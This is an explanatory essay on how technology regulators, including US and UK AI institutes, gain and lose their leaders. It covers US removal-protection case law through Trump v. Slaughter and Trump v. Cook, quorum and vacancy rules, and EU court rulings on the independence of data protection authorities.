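# Leadership turnover and removal protections in young technology oversight bodies

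## How technical regulators get and lose their leaders

An oversight body is a public body that makes rules for a technology or an industry, enforces them, tests products, or reviews what others are doing. Governments have founded such bodies for broadcasting, nuclear power, consumer products, company audits, personal data and, since 2023, advanced AI. A single director or a small board leads each body, and these leaders often leave within a few years of its founding. A term may run out, the first head may take another job, or a president may dismiss a board member. A board may also lose so many members that it can no longer lawfully vote. Different legal rules govern each of these events, and the rules vary between bodies.

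How much harm a leader's departure does depends on what the body can do. A regulator has legal powers over other people. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) lists typical ones: writing rules on how businesses handle personal data, investigating violations and imposing penalties. A review board examines what others do and gives advice. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for instance, holds hearings and sends recommendations to the Department of Energy, which can decline them.

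A testing institute may have no power to demand access to what it tests. The US AI institute is a unit of NIST, the American standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the institute's mission includes evaluating AI systems, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

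A regulator's rules remain binding after its chair quits, but a testing institute has no comparable rules. Its work stops if developers stop sharing their models or if the few people who know how to run the evaluations leave, and no court order will restart it.

### From appointment to vacancy

Every post has an appointing authority, the person or institution with the legal power to fill it. For most top US regulators this is the President, who nominates a candidate for the Senate to confirm, a process that can be slow. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), a survey of 76 federal multi-member bodies, reports that presidents take longer on average to nominate board members than to nominate single heads, and that nominations to boards fail more often. In 14 of the 76 bodies, someone other than the President appoints at least one member. The director of a unit inside a department,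 such as the US AI institute, needs no Senate vote.

A US presidential appointee serves for no set period unless a statute provides otherwise. *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists boards whose members have terms as short as three years (the National Mediation Board) and as long as fourteen (the Federal Reserve's governors). A fixed term by itself sets only the expected length of service, and the President can still remove the appointee early.

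The law determines what grounds, if any, are needed to dismiss a leader early. At-will removal requires no stated reason; in legal language, the office-holder "serves at the pleasure" of someone. For-cause protection permits dismissal only for listed reasons, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and not for a disagreement over policy. The Congressional Research Service found for-cause clauses in the statutes of 16 out of 33 boards with full-time, Senate-confirmed members. Bednar and Phillips, whose wider sample includes scholarship foundations and White House advisory councils, found them in 27 out of 76. Many of these clauses are now probably unenforceable, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the one for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The US AI institute had no statute of its own that could contain such a clause. According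 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a bill to write the institute into law cleared a House committee only that month.

When a term ends, some statutes require the office-holder to leave at once. More often, a holdover provision lets them stay while a successor goes through Senate confirmation. Bednar and Phillips found such provisions for 58 of the 76 bodies they studied. Of these, 25 cap the extra time (at one year for the Consumer Product Safety Commission), and the other 33 let the member stay until a successor arrives. Members can also choose not to stay, and some leave the day their term expires.

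When a body's sole head leaves, an acting head usually runs it temporarily, typically without going through the normal appointment process. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs this for US posts that need Senate confirmation. By default, the departed official's first assistant takes over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). The President may instead pick a senior official from the same agency, or anyone the Senate has already confirmed for another post. If the President has not nominated anyone, the acting head may generally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* from GAO, Congress's audit office. A nomination extends the time. Courts have generally held that an acting head has the same authority as a confirmed one.

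An agency can sometimes avoid the Act's time limit by delegating the head's duties. Some courts read the Act as covering only duties the head may not delegate, and most duties are delegable. On that reading, a subordinate can do nearly everything the head did, indefinitely and without the title. One appeals court adopted this reading while conceding that it leaves the Act a "vanishingly small" scope. Other courts have refused to let an agency delegate a whole office.

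The Act excludes most boards, so they get no acting members, and an empty seat generally stays empty until the Senate confirms somebody. Bednar and Phillips, in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*, use this gap to explain why vacancies can stop a board when they would not stop an agency with one head. A board needs a quorum, the smallest number of members who must be in office or present for it to act, and the wording of the quorum rule affects how many vacancies it can withstand. If the statute for a five-seat board fixes the quorum at three, the board stops when it falls to two members. If the quorum is a majority of the members currently in office, two members can carry on and, if the rule is read literally, so can one. Congress has written the first, stricter kind of rule for 28 of the 76 bodies in *Commission Quorums* and the second, more flexible kind for only four. It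 has written no rule for 35, and many of those boards have adopted lenient ones for themselves.

Without a quorum, most boards cannot issue regulations, bring enforcement cases or decide disputes, though staff may keep using powers the board delegated to them beforehand. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and had a backlog of 3,800 cases when its quorum was restored. Boards lose their quorums through expired terms, resignations, dismissals and slow confirmations, often in combination. A president may dismiss members to get a friendlier majority, but one who dislikes the body's purpose may want it unable to act, and can achieve that by nominating no one.

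### One director or a board

Lawmakers mostly choose between two designs. In the first, a single director sets policy and takes the blame. An acting head can step in quickly, so the body rarely stops working. But its direction is also easy to reverse, because only one person has to be replaced. In *Seila Law* (2020), a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court held that the President must be free to dismiss a lone director who has substantial executive power.

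A multi-member board divides power among several people who have to vote. Members usually serve staggered terms, which end in different years so that no one can replace the whole board at once by waiting. One example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which polices the auditors of listed companies. Under its statute, as it appears in Justia's *2009 US Code* (2009), members serve five years, but four of the first five had shorter terms so that one seat came open on each of the first four anniversaries. After that, one of the five seats expires each year, so an appointing authority that waits for terms to end needs about three years to name a majority.

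Many boards also have a party-balance rule, which typically limits any one party to a bare majority of seats. In *Dismantling Independence*, a 2026 study from the Partnership for Public Service, Piper counts such rules at 23 of 33 full-time federal boards. The rule does not require anyone to fill the other party's seats, and Piper found nine boards operating with no opposition member.

Staggered terms offer little protection if the appointing authority can dismiss members at will, because it can remove in a week members whose terms would have ended over five years. California's privacy agency has a different safeguard. Its five board members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years, but the appointments are split among four authorities so that none can dismiss a majority. The governor names the chair and one other member, and the attorney general,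 the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly name one each.

Being replaced as chair is also less serious than being removed from the commission. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, the President can appoint a new chair with the Senate's consent, and the old chair may stay on as an ordinary commissioner.

Founders have combined these elements in quite different ways.

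| Body | Founded | Top structure | Who can remove the head, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | 1914 | Five commissioners, seven-year terms | President, at will since June 2026 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (US) | 1972 | Five commissioners, seven-year terms | President; for-cause clause probably unenforceable since June 2026 |
| PCAOB (US) | 2002 | Five members, staggered five-year terms | Securities and Exchange Commission, at will since 2010 |
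| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (US) | 2010 | Single director | President, at will since 2020 |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | 2020 | Five-member board, which hires an executive director | The board can dismiss the director at will; each appointing authority can dismiss its own board members at will |
| National privacy regulators in the EU | Varies | Single head or board, by country | National authorities, only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job |
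| US AI institute | 2023 | Director inside NIST | Commerce Department; no statutory grounds as of June 2026 |
| UK AI institute | 2023 | Director inside a government department | The department, under ordinary employment rules |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Director inside the European Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules |

### Why young bodies are more exposed

The new head of an old regulator inherits rules in force, and undoing one normally requires a new rulemaking and then defending the result in court. At a body in its second year, the important rules may still be drafts, and a new head can stop them by leaving them unfinished.

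The other difficulty is that a young body has few staff, most of whom arrived recently and some of whom came because of the leader who has just left. Its budget can also be small. The US AI institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story from the Associated Press. A new body also has few precedents, the decided cases and settled habits that a successor would have to explain abandoning. It has few outside defenders too, because companies have not yet spent heavily on complying with its rules and so lose little if the rules change.

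Part of a new board's vulnerability comes from its legal design. Staggering gives the first members short terms, so a new board turns over faster than it will later. Delegations to staff appear to survive the loss of a quorum only if the board made them beforehand, and a new board may not have done so. A board can also fail to get enough members to start work. Congress created the National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, with a 13-member board, to oversee certain insurance licensing, but the board has never had a quorum. President Obama nominated ten members, the Senate committee did not act, and the next two administrations nominated no one.

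Older agencies can also lose their leaders. The Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board both date from the 1930s, and both lost their quorums in 2025.

### Independence on paper, independence in practice, and direction

Formal independence is the independence a body's statute provides through its rules on terms, dismissal and appointment. De facto independence is how far the body decides in practice without direction from politicians or industry. A body can have one without the other. An official with full for-cause protection may follow the President's wishes out of conviction or ambition, while a body with hardly any protection may be left alone for decades because interference would look bad. Habits of this sort also helped keep US boards bipartisan. Piper reports that, through 2020, the Senate confirmed roughly 90% of Federal Election Commission members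 in cross-party pairs, a practice based on custom. Researchers have tried to measure both kinds of independence, with mixed success.

Readers usually want to know whether a departure changed the body's direction. An outsider can look at five things: the rules the body makes or withdraws, the enforcement cases it brings or drops, what it publishes, how it states its mission, and where it assigns its staff. These do not always change together. A new mission statement is easy to write and may alter little, and a body can change a great deal without any announcement by moving half its investigators to other work.

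Even a clear change after a head departs may have another cause. An election often brings a new head, a new budget and new orders in the same month, and the orders might have produced the change even if the old head had stayed. A head may also resign because the body's direction has already changed. Rules take years to make, so a successor's first big decision may complete a project the predecessor began. It helps to check whether the change began before the departure, whether similar bodies that kept their heads also changed, and whether the new head had the legal power to make the change.

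### Accountability against insulation

The Congressional Research Service gives the usual rationale for protecting these officials from dismissal, which is that specialists who need not fear for their jobs can apply their expertise to hard technical questions with less political pressure. It adds that officials who judge cases should do so at some distance from the executive. Another argument is that the benefits of a safety standard may arrive ten years after its costs, and an official whom a president can dismiss tomorrow has reason to focus on the costs. Supporters also point to the bargain behind many of these statutes. The Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that both the dissent and a concurring justice suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers had it known that a president could control them.

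The case against removal protection is that an official who can fine a company or write a binding rule is using the force of government, and in a democracy someone voters can punish should answer for that. The PCAOB was an extreme example. The Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the commissioners had similar protection from the President. The Court struck down the board's protection in 2010. According to FindLaw's summary, it reasoned that a President who could not control the board, even through the commission, could not hold anyone fully accountable for what the board did. The commission has since been able to remove board members at will, as The Accountant reported at the time. The argument does not depend on the American constitution. Protected officials can be mistaken, slow or too close to the industry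 they regulate, and a for-cause clause does not allow their removal for any of these faults unless it amounts to neglect or misconduct.

The dispute over removal is partly about which elected officials an oversight body should answer to. Defenders of easy removal mean the President, but voters also elect the legislature, whose statute requires the body to do certain work. Bednar and Phillips argue that a dismissal which destroys a quorum may be unconstitutional, because it stops the execution of a law that the President has a duty to carry out. That seems right, but it protects only the body's ability to function, not any particular member whom the President is willing to replace.

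The accountability argument is also weaker for bodies with fewer powers. It applies strongly to a regulator that can impose penalties, but much less to a testing institute that mainly produces measurements, because it is hard to see what voters gain when a minister can dismiss someone over an unwelcome result. Elected officials still have a fair claim to a say in what such an institute tests and how much public money it spends on testing.

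## What US law allows after Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials but, apart from impeachment, none for dismissing them, so the Supreme Court has developed those rules case by case. For ninety years its decisions let Congress protect members of regulatory boards from dismissal. The Court withdrew that permission on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Much of the argument in that case is about what the older cases had decided, and some of those cases still govern officials whom the new ruling did not reach.

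### The cases before 2026

An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster as well as to appoint one. President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent. Myers sued for back pay and lost in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be free to remove people whose conduct he can no longer answer for. The narrow holding was that Congress may not give the Senate a share in dismissals. Taft's reasoning covered executive officers in general, and the justices still disagree about how much of it was binding.

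The Court pulled back nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt alleged none of these. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the salary, and the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It said that a postmaster's work was purely executive, but that the FTC's was "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of a statute and "quasi-judicial" when it heard cases. Congress could protect officials who did that kind of work. In 1958 the Court applied the same reasoning to the War Claims Commission, which only decided claims from people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War.

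*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Prosecution is executive work, so the Court could not justify the protection by calling the job "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". It instead asked whether the restriction stopped the President from doing his constitutional job. It decided that it did not, and upheld the protection by seven votes to one. The Court also gave weight to the counsel's status as an inferior officer, an official supervised by another official below the President.

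In 2010 the Court began striking down removal protections. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, the audit board case, it objected to the two layers of protection between the board and the President. The Court only assumed that the upper layer existed. As Justice Gorsuch pointed out in 2026, the Securities and Exchange commissioners' statute contains no removal protection clause. The Court cut out the board members' protection and left the rest of the statute in force. Because of this remedy, called severance, a company that wins such a case usually faces the same regulator afterwards, under closer presidential control.

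*Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) ended removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had a five-year term and could be dismissed only on the same three grounds as an FTC commissioner. The Court recognised two exceptions to at-will removal, one for expert boards like the FTC and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. If Congress had done so, the commissioners' protection would have lasted six years, until *Slaughter*.

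*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the *Seila Law* rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the President could remove only "for cause". The Court held that the breadth of an agency's powers does not settle the question, in response to the argument that this agency had narrower powers than the consumer bureau. It also refused to void the agency's past decisions merely because its head was unlawfully protected from removal; a challenger had to show that the protection itself caused harm. A young AI regulator therefore could not justify removal protection by pointing to its small remit, but its existing rules would probably survive a successful challenge to that protection.

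### Trump v. Slaughter

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, which left two members from each party. In March, while the Senate was still considering his nominee for the empty seat, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency.

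Both sued, though Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the case. A district court ordered the government to let Slaughter resume her work. The appeals court refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the same clause at the same agency. The Supreme Court then suspended the order, took the case before the appeals court had ruled, and decided against Slaughter, six to three.

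Roberts's argument for the majority starts from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a President. In the 1780s, most states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers considered a plural executive but rejected it because they wanted one identifiable person whom the public could blame. In Roberts's view, other officials are therefore the President's assistants and use power that belongs to him. If they could use it against his wishes, the President would no longer be in charge and could not fairly be held responsible. The Supreme Court therefore concluded that the President's office includes the power to remove such officials at will, although no clause mentions it.

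The majority relied for historical support on a debate in the First Congress. A 1789 bill to create a department of foreign affairs described its secretary as "removable by the President". The House of Representatives deleted those words because they might suggest that Congress was granting the removal power, and replaced them with a clause that assumed the President already had it.

Under the majority's test, an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC does so in three ways. It writes rules with the force of law, for instance on how websites must obtain parental consent before collecting children's data. It investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own hearings. It also sues in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek; a suit against Amazon produced a $2.5 billion judgment in 2025. Roberts called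 each of these powers executive, so the ruling probably covers any agency that has at least one of them.

The Court overruled what little remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the proposition that an agency that exercises no part of the executive power need not be under presidential control. Slaughter had argued that Congress built dozens of agencies in reliance on the old rule. The majority answered that Congress could not acquire a power belonging to the President by using it for a long time. It added that an agency insulated from the President is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more obedient to Congress.

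Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but was worried that the President now controls the agencies' rulemaking and judging as well as their enforcement. Congress gave the agencies those powers by a simple majority, but would need two-thirds of each house to take them back over a president's veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate. He wrote only for himself, but if his view prevailed, courts could strike down a statute that told a commission to license AI models "in the public interest" with little further guidance, even if the President could fire every commissioner.

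Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, disputed nearly every step of the majority's reasoning. She read the 1789 debate in Congress as being about whether the President could dismiss officials without an express grant from Congress, not whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. She read *Myers* as a case about requiring the Senate's consent to a removal. The President also has other means of control, such as naming the FTC's chair and influencing its budget. The commission's priorities changed markedly from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden while the removal protection was in force.

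She also argued that at-will removal undermines the other safeguards in these statutes, and the events of March 2025 support her argument. By firing two commissioners, the President left the commission with two Republicans and no Democrats without breaking any party-balance rule. The majority said little about this. Its best point was that *Humphrey's Executor* rested on the claim that the FTC exercised no executive power at all, a claim that neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended for the modern commission.

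### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, however, the Supreme Court ruled against the president in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve. Her term runs to 2038, and the statute allows her removal only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing her over an allegation of mortgage fraud from before she took office. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook sued, and a district court kept her in the job while the case went on. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and five justices refused.

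Most of the ruling concerns what a valid for-cause clause requires. Courts may review the President's reasons. "Cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. An official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must also receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though an exchange of documents may be enough. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not qualify as notice. The President may try again to remove Cook with proper procedure, and the Court did not decide whether the allegation would justify removal.

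The government had conceded that Cook's removal protection was constitutional, but the majority addressed the question because Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the protection was unconstitutional. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States and upheld its independence based on their history. The First Bank, chartered in 1791, had directors who answered only to private stockholders. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, and the President could appoint and remove only five of them. Thomas objected that the early banks had no regulatory power over anyone, while the Federal Reserve regulates much of the banking system.

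In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) described *Cook* as the only exception so far to the general rule, and suggested that courts might judge other claimed exceptions by looking for founding-era precedents. A new AI regulator would have trouble finding one. The closest 1790s equivalent to a testing body was perhaps the Mint Board, whose members, including the Chief Justice, oversaw the yearly assay of new coins. Sotomayor cited it as an early example of independence. The majority in *Slaughter* replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire, and that he could have removed even the Chief Justice from the board.

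A more ambitious argument would start from the purpose of the exception. The *Cook* majority said that the tradition need not stay "trapped in amber", and that the principle that mattered was keeping monetary policy free from political interference. A defender of an independent AI tester might say that markets and the public rely on its measurements much as they rely on monetary policy. But the majority confined its principle to monetary policy. Justice Barrett asked in dissent whether history might allow other exceptions, and complained that the Court had not said.

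The votes are also discouraging for a new exception. Roberts wrote the majority opinions in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*, as Bomboy (2026) noted in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, and only he and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. A new exception would probably need both of their votes and those of the three *Slaughter* dissenters. Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Cook* stressed the long tradition of central bank independence and the danger of turmoil in the world economy. A new AI commission would have no such tradition and would struggle to prove that removing its members risked similar turmoil.

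Housing the new body inside the Federal Reserve seems no more likely to protect its leaders from removal. The Court warned in a footnote that it was not approving extra regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy. The consumer bureau in *Seila Law* was formally part of the Federal Reserve System, but the Court still struck down its director's removal protection.

### What the Court left open

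The largest gap concerns inferior officers. Decisions from 1886 and 1988 allow Congress to restrict the removal of some of them, and the majority in *Slaughter* neither overruled those decisions nor promised to keep them. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Congress may still limit the grounds on which a department head dismisses a subordinate and, separately, whether the President may now dismiss that subordinate directly. The law has long assumed that whoever appoints an officer also holds the power to remove them. Gorsuch described the holding as one about "principal officers", which would leave the older decisions in place. The majority, however, quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence that runs down to "the lowest officers", and the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the same logic applies to inferior officers.

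Ordinary civil servants have statutory protection against arbitrary dismissal, and the ruling did not remove it. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and notably stated no exception for the civil service. A president can also weaken the protection without a court ruling. The civil service laws exempt jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and Gorsuch noted that the government put tens of thousands more positions into that category in 2026. A testing institute depends on its specialists, so weaker protection for them could matter more than anything that happens to its director.

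The Court also left specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, out of its ruling. Sotomayor welcomed this but could not see the reason for it, because the majority also treats judging by executive agencies as executive power. Mostly hearing cases does little to protect an agency's members from removal. The Congressional Research Service recounts a 2025 interim order in which the justices thought the Merit Systems Protection Board likely exercised "considerable executive power" and let the President keep a dismissed member out of office while she sued.

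Removal protections have the best textual support in bodies that only advise or measure. The Supreme Court repeated a distinction from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) between the power to bring lawsuits, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. The Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with Congress's own functions, so long as it does not "foist" them on the President. The boundary is still unclear. Justice Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the decision may transform. If she is right, investigative power does not exempt an executive-branch body from the rule.

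The Court let Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights in the Library of Congress, stay in office during her lawsuit over her removal. This is one small sign of how the justices may treat officials closer to Congress, but the Court said expressly that it was not ruling on the merits.

### Three imaginary AI bodies

Suppose Congress creates an AI licensing commission with five members, seven-year terms and a limit on how many members may come from one party. Developers need its permission to train models above a certain size. It writes safety rules, holds hearings and fines companies that break the rules. Congress could not lawfully give its members for-cause protection, because the commission would do at least two of the three things that made the FTC executive. Under *Collins*, regulating only a handful of companies would not exempt it. If Congress included the protection anyway, a court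 would probably strike that clause and leave the commission running, with members the President could dismiss at will. *Slaughter* did not strike down fixed terms, party-balance rules, or the quorum and supermajority rules that some propose as substitutes for removal protection.

Congress might be able to protect a few more officials from removal by creating a separate tribunal that only hears appeals against licence refusals. Its members could argue that it resembles the Tax Court, or the War Claims Commission, whose members the Supreme Court protected from at-will removal in 1958. That argument would be uncertain, because the 1958 decision applied *Humphrey's Executor*.

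A testing institute inside the Commerce Department might have a director appointed by the Secretary, test models that companies submit voluntarily, and publish its findings. On the precedents that still stand, Congress could probably provide that the Secretary may dismiss the director only for cause. The better argument for such a clause is that the director is an inferior officer with limited duties and no say over policy, or perhaps only an employee. There would be one layer of protection, unlike at the audit board, because the President could still fire the Secretary at will. The argument that measurement is not executive power is probably weaker, because the institute sits in an executive department and works for the Secretary, whereas the surviving part of *Humphrey's Executor* is about bodies outside the executive branch.

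The clause would give the director modest protection. A president who wanted to remove the director could replace the Secretary with someone willing to find a cause, and a court might eventually hold that the President can dismiss the director personally. The clause would also become harder to defend if Congress gave the institute more power. A director who could demand access to a company's models, or block their release, would be acting against private parties and would look much more like a policymaker. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the director secure tenure and giving the institute powers that don't depend on companies' consent.

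The last body is an advisory panel of nine experts with fixed terms who hold hearings, commission studies and report to Congress on the risks of AI. It has no power to issue orders or fines. Of the three bodies, it has the strongest claim to removal protection for its leaders, especially if the statute places it in the legislative branch and makes Congress its main audience. A panel set up to advise the President would have a weaker claim, since he could fairly say that Congress was forcing advisers on him. Protection would still be useful for a panel without enforcement powers, because its work could embarrass an administration and its members may write more candidly if nobody can dismiss them for it.

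### State agencies

*Slaughter* does not bind the states directly, because it interprets Article II, which concerns the federal executive. A governor's power to remove members of a state AI or privacy agency comes from that state's constitution and statutes, and a state may protect those members if its constitution permits. The majority's main argument also applies poorly to many states, because their voters elect several executive officials separately. Californians, for instance, elect their attorney general. Roberts himself described how differently the early states arranged their executives, with governors who could do little without a council. A state court could still read its own constitution the way he read the federal one, so the founders of a state agency need to check their state's case law before they rely on a for-cause clause.

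## European limits on dismissing privacy regulators

European Union law bars governments from dismissing the people who run data protection authorities over policy disagreements, a protection that *Slaughter* forbids in the United States. Every member state must have such an authority, which investigates how companies and public bodies use personal information and can impose fines. The rule began with a 1995 directive that required these authorities to act with "complete independence" but set no term of office or grounds for dismissal. The EU's top court established most of the rest of the rule between 2010 and 2014, in three cases that the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought against Germany, Austria and Hungary.

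### What "complete independence" means

In Germany, regional governments oversaw the authorities that regulated private companies' use of data. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*, Germany argued that an authority needed independence only from the companies it supervised, and that government scrutiny was internal monitoring rather than outside influence. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (2010), partly because a government may itself be an interested party, for example if it wants a company's data for tax collection or policing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2010), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, stressed this reason when it welcomed the ruling.

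The Court required only a risk that a ministry would interfere, not proof that one had, because officials who know that a ministry reviews their decisions may start making the decisions they think it wants. The Court called this "prior compliance", and both later rulings rely on the idea.

Germany also argued, much as Chief Justice Roberts did sixteen years later, that in a democracy officials must answer to a government that answers to parliament. The Court replied that parliament can still choose an authority's leaders, define its powers and demand reports, and that courts can review its decisions. The EU law scholar Peers (2014) describes Germany's fault as too much parliamentary accountability. This is slightly misleading, because the Court objected to supervision by governments and left parliaments considerable influence.

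In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Austria over less obvious ties between its data protection commission and the government. A federal civil servant who answered to a superior managed the commission's daily business, its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor could demand information about anything it did. Austria thought it was enough that the commission's members took no instructions. The Court allowed a ministry to hold the commission's budget, but later legislation withdrew that permission.

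### Hungary ends a term early

The Hungarian case was the first of the three to concern dismissal itself. Parliament had chosen András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. By law, it could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and only for a conflict of interest, long incapacity or a serious failing such as a false declaration of assets. Parliament instead adopted a new constitution, with a transitional provision that ended Jóri's term when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, two years and nine months early.

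Hungary replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority. The prime minister proposed Attila Péterfalvi, who had been commissioner from 2001 to 2007, to lead it, and the president appointed him for nine years.

Jóri had conducted high-profile investigations of the government, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. In autumn 2011 he also sued the justice minister over a speech in parliament, a case he lost twice, according to the Hungarian government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*. The Court did not examine the motive for his removal, and its reasoning did not require it to.

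Hungary mainly argued that independence concerns how an authority does its work. It said that the new authority took no instructions from anyone and that the directive gave no individual a right to keep a particular job. It also argued that since each state may choose its own institutional model, it must be free to choose new people when it changes the model. Hungary added that Jóri had opposed the reform and said he would not lead the new body. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract* reports that Advocate General Wathelet, the Court's adviser on the case, observed that nobody had officially offered Jóri the post.

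In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the idea of prior compliance from supervision to dismissal. If a state could cut a term short without following its own removal rules, the head of the authority would work under that threat for the whole term and might try to please the government. Complete independence therefore includes the right to serve the full term, unless the state removes the official under the applicable rules and safeguards.

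Reorganising the regulator did not justify ending Jóri's term early. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one took over his open files. Hungary could have made transitional arrangements for him to finish his term. It could not rely on its constitution either, because a member state cannot use domestic law of any rank to justify a breach of EU law.

Hungary argued that if fear of losing a post can distort an official's judgement, so can hope of another term or a better post. On the Commission's logic, it said, the directive would also have to rule out second terms and later public appointments. The argument deserved a reply, but the Court did not address it, and EU law still lets states offer second terms.

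The ruling came too late to help Jóri much. The Commission sent its first formal letter on 17 January 2012, but the Court did not rule until April 2014, less than six months before his term would have ended. In this kind of case, the Court declares that a state has broken the law, and the state must then work out how to comply. Hungary had argued that it could not comply, because reinstating Jóri would mean dismissing his successor, Péterfalvi, early and repeating the offence. The Court answered that this difficulty did not prevent it from ruling, and it refused to declare that its judgment left Péterfalvi's term unaffected.

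Privacy Laws & Business took the refusal to imply that Jóri should return to office, but he did not. Péterfalvi was still signing as president of the new authority, known by its Hungarian acronym NAIH, in its *Annual report of the National Authority for Data Protection* (2015). He signed again in February 2025, in NAIH's *Report of the Hungarian National Authority for Data Protection* (2025), four years after his first nine-year term ended.

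The Commission had more success with the rules for the new post. In April 2012, before the case reached the Court, Hungary rewrote the grounds for dismissing the new authority's head to meet the Commission's objections. Hungary has since elected a new government, according to Media Defence's *Hungary*. The judgment came too late to help Jóri, but it protects any authority head whom the new government inherits and would like to replace.

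The effect of the change of head on the authority's direction is less clear. Péterfalvi wrote in 2015 that the reform had strengthened privacy protection, because the commissioner had relied mainly on persuasion and the new authority could punish. The authority registered 3,030 cases in 2014 and opened formal data protection proceedings in 30 of them. Those figures are weak evidence of whether Péterfalvi was as willing as Jóri to investigate ministers.

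### Articles 52 to 54 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, turned much of this case law into written rules. Article 52 repeats the duty of complete independence. Members may not take instructions or hold outside jobs incompatible with their duties, and the state must provide enough money, premises and staff. The authority must choose its own staff, who answer only to its members, so a state could no longer copy the Austrian arrangement. The authority must also have a separate, public annual budget. According to the recitals in *Article 52*, an annotated text by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, independence does not exempt an authority from financial monitoring or judicial review.

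Article 53, headed *General conditions for the members of the supervisory authority*, lets a parliament, government, head of state or independent body appoint members through a transparent procedure. A state may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, or if the member no longer meets the conditions required for the job. Unlike the usual American clause, the list does not include inefficiency, so a government cannot dismiss a regulator merely for being slow.

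Article 54 sets a minimum term of four years. States could shorten some of the first appointments after May 2016, but only to stagger the terms. Each state decides whether and how often members may serve again. Four years is a weak guarantee compared with the seven-year terms common in the United States. Parliaments also last about four years, so a government that wins one election can usually expect to fill the post before the next.

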